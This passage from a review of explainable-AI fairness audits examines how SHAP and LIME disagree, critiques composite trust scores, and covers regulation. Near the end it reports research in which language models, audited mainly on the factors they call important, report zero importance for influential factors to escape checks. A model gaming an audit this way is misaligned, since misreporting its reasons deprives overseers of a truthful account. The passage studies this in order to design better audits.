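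Dropping completeness doesn't guarantee better answers. In the one-feature example, Taimeskhanov and Garreau's averaging rule would give each model a score equal to its output at the input. That score is 1 for both models, so the user still couldn't tell which one was rising. Anyone proposing a new method has to show both that the theorem doesn't cover it and that it answers the user's question.

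The theorem also doesn't cover methods that read a network's weights or activations, unless they turn what they read into complete and linear attributions. Integrated gradients does this by adding up the network's gradients along the path, and the sum no longer shows where the output rose and where it fell. The theorem provides no evidence for or against probes and learned features.

### Can explanations certify procedural fairness?

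In their 2026 survey, Popoola and Sheppard argue more broadly that explanation methods applied after training are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness" if they have access only to a model's inputs and outputs. Their proposition is that for any such method, there is a fair model and an unfair model with identical distributions of explanations.

The proposition conflicts with the survey's own definition of fairness. Under conditional invariance, a model is fair if, among people with the same relevant features, each group gets the same mix of explanations. If two models get the same explanation for every person, each group's mix is the same for both models, so either both models are fair or neither is.

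The proposition can be true if "identical distributions" refers only to the overall mix of explanations. Suppose all applicants have the same relevant features, and half are in group 0 and half in group 1. Income explains one model's decisions for half of each group, and debt explains them for the other half. For a second model, income explains the decisions for everyone in group 1, and debt explains them for everyone in group 0. The overall mix is half income and half debt for both models, but an auditor who knows each applicant's group can tell the models apart.

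A proof needs a definition of fairness that doesn't depend on the explanations, such as whether switching someone's group changes the score the model gives them. The question is then whether an unfair model could get the same explanations as a fair one. Popoola and Sheppard's proof sketch considers a model that behaves like a fair model on every input the auditor queries and like an unfair model on the inputs it receives in use. Its explanations match the fair model's because the auditor sees only the fair behaviour.

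This requires the auditor's queries to miss every real input on which the fair and unfair models differ. That could happen if the auditor used only artificial cases or an old test set, but not if the auditor explained the decisions of a random sample of current applicants that included some who were treated unfairly. SHAP runs the model on each applicant whose decision it explains. The attributions and the base value add up to the model's output (a property called completeness), so two models that give an applicant different scores can't have the same base value and the same attributions for that applicant.

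The sketch therefore supports a claim only about the inputs that the auditor queries. If two models gave the same output for every possible input, each applicant would get the same result from both. The models could still differ internally. For example, one lender's model might calculate 0.8 × income, while another's might calculate the same amount but add 0.4 × group and then subtract it. Someone who considers the second lender's procedure unfair needs to look inside the model, but that is a different argument from the one in the sketch.

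A narrower version of the claim does hold. No finite number of queries can guarantee that a model is fair for every possible input, unless the auditor knows something that limits how the model can behave on untested inputs. Random sampling can still support a statistical guarantee, as in the example with 300 applicants, if the sample comes from the people the model will be used on and the audited model is the one in use. These conditions matter because researchers have built models whose explanations look fair even though their decisions are unfair.

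Popoola and Sheppard add a causal argument. Each person belongs to only one group, so nobody observes the explanation they would have received as a member of the other. Popoola and Sheppard infer that even unlimited data would not be enough to certify fairness from outputs. But an auditor who can query the model can change the group recorded for a person and compute the second explanation. The auditor still can't observe how the person's education, income or work history would have differed if they had belonged to the other group. Estimating that requires a causal model of people's lives, which some measures of recourse cost also use, and the auditor couldn't get one by reading the network's weights.

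The survey's definition doesn't require this information because it compares different people who share the same relevant features. If each group has enough such people, an auditor can estimate the two mixes of explanations from ordinary data.

Popoola and Sheppard prefer models that are interpretable by design, such as scorecards, which add up a fixed number of points for each answer on a form. Anyone who can read a scorecard can confirm that it gives no points for sex or race, and so does not use either directly for any possible applicant. Querying an unrestricted model cannot establish this.

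## Are the scores stable enough to compare models or set a pass mark?

Two auditors may compute different explanation-derived scores for the same model, because each has to choose an explanation method, a baseline and a sample of cases. A regulator setting a pass mark, such as "no more than 20% of the attribution may go to postcode", would need to know how much these choices can change the score. Anyone comparing models also needs to know that the differences in score come from the models rather than from these choices.

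### Equally accurate models, different explanations

Two models can make identical predictions and still get different attributions. Suppose every applicant in a lender's data has savings equal to their income, on a standardised scale. A model that uses only income and an otherwise identical model that uses only savings then produce matching scores for each applicant. Interventional SHAP gives all the credit to income for the first model and to savings for the second, because it also runs the models on artificial applicants whose income and savings differ. Conditional SHAP gives each feature half the credit in both models, because knowing either feature reveals the other.

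*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often accurate models disagree in this way. The study trained five models on each of 24 datasets, from fields such as medicine, finance and criminal justice. Four of the models combined many decision trees, and the fifth was a logistic regression. Their average accuracies were close, at 79.2% for the logistic regression and 81.8% to 82.7% for the others. The study kept only the test cases where all five models made the same prediction, an average of 68.3%. It then used a rank correlation to compare how each pair of models ranked the features by SHAP value.

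Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the three most important features.

On the Adult income data, the study compared the logistic regression with XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, for 200 people who got the same prediction from both. The logistic regression's top three features were consistently years of education, sex and age, while XGBoost's were marital status, relationship and occupation. Under an audit rule that bars sex from the top three features, the logistic regression would fail and XGBoost would pass. But XGBoost may still have used information about sex through "relationship", which is a proxy for it.

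Both explanations can be correct, because the two models are different functions. An auditor examining the model a bank uses has no reason to expect its explanations to match another model's. The disagreement matters more to someone who treats an attribution as the reason for an outcome in the world, or who chooses a model for its accuracy and assumes it will have the same fairness score as a similarly accurate model.

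Thackshanaramana argues that the type of model causes the disagreement, and that more data won't remove it if the features interact, because a linear model can't represent interactions. The experiments support this less strongly than the paper suggests. In the main control, two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 for XGBoost and logistic regression. But the study used XGBoost's default settings, which involve no randomness, so the two models were almost certainly identical. Neural networks do vary when retrained, and pairs of them had an average correlation of 0.55, only slightly above the 0.51 to 0.53 for pairs of different model types.

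The explanation method may also have contributed. The study computed SHAP values with one algorithm for the tree-based models and another for the logistic regression, and the two algorithms can fill in missing features differently. When the study used LIME instead, on five of the datasets, the difference between tree-only pairs and mixed pairs fell from 0.261 to 0.078.

### A score for agreement between models

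To identify the cases where models agree, Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlation over every pair of models:

R(x) = average of ρ(φ(x) from model i, φ(x) from model j) over all pairs i, j

where φ(x) is a model's list of attributions for case x and ρ is the rank correlation. Five models make ten pairs.

One of the paper's examples is a defendant whom all the models rate as high-risk. XGBoost ranks the reasons as prior convictions, age, seriousness of the charge, juvenile felonies and sex. The logistic regression ranks them as age, prior convictions, sex, seriousness of the charge and race. If a feature missing from one list counts as last, the ranks of the six features differ by 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 12, so

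ρ = 1 − 6 × 12 / (6 × (6² − 1)) = 0.66

The paper gives 0.30 for this pair, which doesn't match the rankings it lists. The correct figure shows a weakness of rank correlation, since two explanations can agree fairly well by this measure and still give the defendant different main reasons.

Thackshanaramana tested R by computing it from four models and checking whether the fifth agreed with them. The fifth model agreed in 89.2% of cases with R above 0.7 and 34.1% of cases with R below 0.5. Thackshanaramana suggests that developers report an explanation with confidence only when R is above 0.7, but acknowledges that the thresholds and the test results come from the same data. Four of the five models were also tree-based, so the held-out model was usually similar to most of the others. The 89.2% is therefore weak evidence of whether a neural network would agree.

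Agreement doesn't show that a model is using good evidence either. If five pneumonia detectors all learn to rely on the same hospital mark, their explanations may agree almost perfectly. R is most useful as a warning against presenting one model's explanation as the only possible account of a case. Computing R requires several trained models. A developer may have these while choosing between models, but an outside auditor often won't.

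### Different methods and baselines

The choice of explanation method can reverse the conclusion even for a single model. In the reoffending test from Popoola and Sheppard's survey, the gap in stability between groups was significant only when the researchers averaged SHAP with LIME.

The baseline can have an equally large effect. Suppose a lender scores applicants as 0.8 × income − 0.4 × postcode, where postcode is 1 in a penalised area and 0 elsewhere. An applicant from the penalised area has an income of +1.5. The auditor allows postcode at most 20% of the attribution, ignoring signs.

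| Baseline | Average income | Average postcode | Attribution to income | Attribution to postcode | Postcode's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 14% |
| Approved applicants | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 43% |

The decision passes with the first baseline and fails with the second. Both baselines are reasonable. The first compares the applicant with everyone who applied, and the second with only the successful applicants.

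Random variation is easier to deal with than the choice of baseline, because an auditor can average it out by running a method several times. Thackshanaramana found that repeated SHAP estimates for the logistic regression had a variance of 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models. The SHAP values for the tree-based models didn't vary, because the algorithm computes them exactly.

A standard could require everyone to use the same method, version and baseline. Scores would then be easier to compare, but they could all be wrong in the same way. A standard that required own-group baselines, for example, would hide every lender's direct use of group membership.

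### A trust score for explanations

Some researchers combine several measures into a single number. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose a trust score:

T = α × robustness + β × fidelity, where α + β = 1

The robustness score is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between a case's original feature importances and those found after adding a little random noise to the case, repeated ten times. An explanation that never changes scores 1. The fidelity score measures how far the model's output moves when the features that the explanation ranks highest are replaced with their average values. The two scores have equal weight unless a user chooses otherwise.

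If robustness and fidelity are weighted equally, an explanation with a robustness of 0.9 and a fidelity of 0.5 gets a trust score of 0.7, and so does one with a robustness of 0.5 and a fidelity of 0.9. The first explanation is stable but describes the model poorly, so a lender who used it in refusal letters might give similar applicants the same wrong reasons. The second describes the model well but may change if an applicant's income changes by a few pounds.

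Ralinirina and colleagues applied the score to models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar's regions from 83 indicators, such as rainfall and rice production. They had 253 records and computed trust scores on 30 of them.

| Model | Trust score with SHAP | Trust score with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.850 | 0.756 |
| XGBoost | 0.799 | 0.640 |
| Neural network | 0.729 | 0.812 |

The neural network ranks last with SHAP and first with LIME, and a pass mark of 0.8 would reject it with SHAP but accept it with LIME.

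Much of this conflict comes from a mistake in the fidelity measure. The published formula is

fidelity = 1 − |output − output without the top features| / |output|

which equals 1 when removing the top features changes nothing. The paper describes a fidelity near 1 as a sign that removing them noticeably changes the output, which is the opposite. The results fit the formula and not the description. Removing LIME's top three features changed the neural network's output by 1.6% on average, and removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16.1%. SHAP had found features that mattered more, but LIME got the higher fidelity.

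Reversing the fidelity measure changes which model looks best. XGBoost now scores highest and the neural network lowest with both SHAP and LIME. The SHAP scores become 0.55 for the random forest, 0.68 for XGBoost and 0.47 for the neural network. The LIME scores become 0.44, 0.52 and 0.43, in the same order.

The published ranking is also sensitive to the weights. The neural network with LIME scores 0.812 and XGBoost with SHAP scores 0.799, but raising the weight on robustness from 0.50 to 0.53 reverses their order.

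Even with a corrected formula, the trust score would measure the quality of the explanation rather than of the model. When Ralinirina and colleagues retrained the neural network with settings meant to reduce overfitting, its test AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.888, but its trust score with SHAP rose from 0.729 to 0.807. A lender's model that penalised women could also get a high trust score if the explanations showed the penalty accurately and consistently.

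### What a total hides

Other combined scores do grade the model, but they make little or no use of explanations. In *Benchmarking Trust*, Rutinowski, Klüttermann and colleagues base their FRIES score on experts' opinions about fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. For each aspect, an expert picks one to three risks, such as biased decisions or exposure of private data. The expert rates each risk from 0 to 10 on how unlikely it is, how little harm it would do and how easily somebody would detect it. The risk's score is the cube root of the product of the three ratings. For example, ratings of 4, 4 and 8 give a score of 5.04. The total is a weighted average of the five aspects, which count for 20% each unless the expert changes the weights.

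Ten machine-learning researchers used the method to rate three models and three datasets. They gave GPT-3, an early language model, an average of 3.19 and the object detector YOLO 5.81. Their ratings of YOLO's safety covered nearly the whole scale. They also disagreed about DukeMTMC, even though its violation of privacy is well known. This retracted dataset contains videos of people recorded on a university campus without their knowledge. Some raters gave it 0 and two gave it 5, so whether it met a pass mark of 4 would have depended on who rated it.

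The weighted average can also hide a failure that should be decisive. Rutinowski and colleagues intend a rating of 0 to mean that nobody should trust the model at all, but in their algorithm a 0 affects only its own aspect. A model with 0 for safety and 10 for everything else would still total 8 out of 10.

In *RAISE*, Nguyen and Do (2025) replace opinions with 21 measures in four dimensions: explainability, fairness, sustainability and robustness. The explainability measures rate the quality of SHAP explanations, so this part of the overall score is again a grade for the explanation. The fairness measures compare outcomes for men and women, and the sustainability measures cover computing costs and carbon emissions. Nguyen and Do average the measures within each dimension, then average the four dimensions. The table shows their results for three neural networks on the German credit data.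 Its last column leaves out sustainability.

| Network | Explainability | Fairness | Sustainability | Robustness | Total | Total without sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 0.541 | 0.900 | 0.986 | 0.914 | 0.835 | 0.785 |
| ResNet | 0.502 | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.613 | 0.746 | 0.672 |
| Transformer | 0.556 | 0.940 | 0.248 | 0.817 | 0.640 | 0.771 |

The ResNet beats the transformer only because it needs less computing. A bank that cared about fairness and robustness would prefer the transformer, which does better on both.

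The simple network had the winning total even though its false positive rates for men and women differed by 33 percentage points. Its fairness score was still 0.900 because the score averages this gap with other measures. The published fairness scores include only four of the six fairness measures, leaving out demographic parity and equalised odds. Including them would lower the simple network's fairness score to 0.860 and raise the ResNet's to 0.904.

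A model's total also depends on which other models it is compared with, so a fixed pass mark makes little sense. Nguyen and Do scale the sustainability measures by the highest value among the models they compare. The transformer gets 0 for computing operations because it needs the most, and its score would rise if they added a larger model.

The SAFE metrics measure sustainability (robustness to anomalous or manipulated data), accuracy, fairness and explainability. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, all four use the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show income inequality. Using the same mathematics may make the four measures easier to put on one scale, but it doesn't determine how much accuracy should compensate for a given amount of unfairness.

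Someone has to choose the weights, and equal weights are a choice too. In the benchmark by Nguyen and Do, equal weights let a gain of 0.1 in sustainability make up for a loss of 0.1 in fairness. A rejected applicant would probably not accept that exchange, but the company that pays for the computing might. A company that chooses the weights after seeing the results can often make its preferred model win. An auditor could prevent this by fixing the weights in advance, or by setting a minimum for each dimension so that a good result in one can't offset a failure in another. Nguyen and Do consider the separate scores more informative than the total.

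### Training a model to improve its score

A developer who expects an auditor to use a particular score has a reason to train the model to score well on it. This makes the model better only if the training improves the property the score is meant to measure, not just the score.

Wang and colleagues, who devised the matched-pairs score GPF_FAE, tried two ways of repairing unfair models. In the first, they removed the features that their one-feature-at-a-time test had flagged and retrained the model. In the second, they kept the features but trained the existing model further, with a penalty on those features' influence. Average accuracy over nine datasets fell from 83.3% to 82.5% with the first method and to 81.5% with the second. Both methods raised GPF_FAE and made outcomes more equal.

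The improvement in GPF_FAE was predictable, because the researchers had used the same kind of test to choose the features. The more equal outcomes are better evidence, since the researchers hadn't selected the features by their effect on outcomes. Neither repair involved training directly on GPF_FAE, so the results don't show what would happen if a developer trained on it.

The second repair also carries a risk, because it could hide unfairness. Wang and colleagues adapted it from work in which Dimanov and colleagues made the attribution to a sensitive attribute almost disappear while the model's outcomes remained unfair. Wang and colleagues accept that a low attribution doesn't prove fair outcomes, but argue that the penalty still reduces the attribute's influence on decisions.

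A model repaired by penalising its gradients can still depend on the penalised feature, because the penalty acts only at the recorded values. Suppose a model records sex as 0 or 1, and its output is flat near 0, rises by 0.4 around 0.5, and is flat again near 1. The gradient for sex is zero for every real person, although switching someone's sex would change the output by 0.4. SHAP would detect this step because it runs the model with both values, but a score that multiplied each feature by its gradient would miss it. An auditor should therefore test a repaired model with a different method from the one used in training.

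Popoola and Sheppard trained on their own score, GCIG, which compares explanations made with different group baselines. They added two penalties to the ordinary training objective, one for GCIG and one for unequal error rates. The error gap in the table is the equalised odds gap.

| Data | F1, ordinary training | F1, with both penalties | Error gap, ordinary training | Error gap, with both penalties |
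|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.830 | 0.833 | 0.333 | 0.120 |
| COMPAS | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Adult | 0.669 | 0.676 | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| Bank marketing | 0.538 | 0.534 | 0.076 | 0.062 |

Lowering GCIG barely changed predictive performance. Outcomes became much more equal only on the German data, which is so small that the gap in outcomes can vary widely between runs. That improvement could also have come entirely from the penalty for unequal errors rather than the GCIG penalty.

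Popoola and Sheppard tested the penalties separately and together on COMPAS. The GCIG penalty alone lowered GCIG from 0.030 to 0.028 and left the error gap at 0.017. Using only the penalty for unequal errors raised GCIG to 0.034, and using both penalties lowered it to 0.023. They found no evidence that training on explanations makes outcomes fairer, but the error gap was already too small to shrink much. A better test would use data with a large gap and check the trained model with another measure of procedural fairness, such as matched pairs.

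### Audits that reward leaving things out

The rule for choosing what to check can also give a model a reason to misreport. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, study language models that state how much each part of a question influenced their answer. The model gives each factor a number from 0 to 1. To check a factor, an auditor alters it three times and records the share of alterations that change the answer. The penalty is

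(reported importance − measured share)²

If the auditor checks every factor equally often, the model does best by reporting honestly. But checking takes many runs, so an auditor may prefer to check mainly the factors the model reports as important. The model can then avoid checks by reporting that no factor mattered.

Suppose a question has two factors, and altering either one changes the answer half the time. An honest report gives 0.5 to both. With three alterations, the measured share can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so even an honest report gets a penalty, which averages 0.083 for each factor checked. If the auditor can check only one factor, the honest report's average penalty is 0.083. A report of zero for both factors leads to no checks and therefore no penalty.

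Zhang and colleagues used influence measurements from 4,000 test cases to calculate what an ideal agent would report if it only maximized its score. When checks were proportional to reported importance, the agent reported 63.1% of factors truthfully and reported zero importance for the other 36.9%. With an added bonus for each factor reported and checked, it instead reported an importance of about 0.39 for factors that had no influence. When the checks didn't depend on the report, all its reports were truthful.

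A compromise worked almost as well. The auditor spreads 10% of the checks evenly over all factors and directs the other 90% at the factors the model reports as important. This brought truthful reporting back to about 98% without adding checks.

How high the floor needs to be depends on the factors. In the example with two factors, 10% isn't enough. Reporting zero for both leads to a check one time in ten, with an average penalty of 0.333 when checked. The expected penalty is therefore 0.033, still less than the 0.083 for honest reporting. The floor would have to exceed 25% for honest reporting to have the lower expected penalty. The 10% floor probably did so well in the study because many factors changed the answer either always or never, and honest reports about such factors get no penalty.

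Zhang and colleagues also tested five language models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. When the prompt listed the expected reward for each possible report and told the models to pick the highest, they almost always did, which mainly shows that they could find the largest number in a list. Given only a description of the audit rule, they were much less likely to work out that honest reporting was the best strategy under independent checks. Over repeated rounds with feedback, proportional checks led to more omissions, as the theory predicts. None of the models had been trained on these rewards, and such training could strengthen the effect.

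This score grades a model's stated reasons, but a similar incentive applies when auditors use explanations to decide what to investigate. If an auditor follows up only the features with high attributions, a lender benefits from an explanation method that assigns low attributions to sex and its proxies. The auditor can remove much of this advantage by also choosing some features at random and testing whether changing them affects the decisions.

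### Do laws and standards accept these scores?

As of late 2026, the EU's AI Act, US credit rules and ISO standards don't appear to accept an explanation-derived score as sufficient proof that a model is fair, reliable or safe. Nguyen and Do say the AI Act defines what developers must achieve but not how to verify it with numbers. Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation of it, but doesn't set a pass mark for the model. The technical standards that support the Act could still specify measures and thresholds.

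Wang and colleagues point out that the AI Act and the OECD's AI principles generally don't distinguish fair procedures from fair outcomes. A developer with a good GPF_FAE score would therefore have to argue that the score is relevant to a legal requirement that doesn't mention procedural fairness. Wang and colleagues leave the score's possible use in regulation and standards to future work.

In the US, Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for finding the principal reasons that lenders must give rejected applicants, so a lender can use SHAP to choose the reasons for a rejection letter. Using a SHAP-based score to show that the model treats groups alike is a different use, and an accurate letter could even reveal that the model treats them differently. A regulator or court could consider such a score along with other evidence, but the lender would have to show that the score was valid for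 that purpose.

ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, sets requirements for an organisation's processes, not a minimum score for its models. An organisation could meet the standard with a sound procedure for assessing fairness, whichever measures it used.

The OECD lists the SAFE metrics in its catalogue but states that neither it nor its member countries have vetted or endorsed the tools there. According to the SAFE entry, no standardised metrics yet exist for an overall assessment of whether an AI application is trustworthy.
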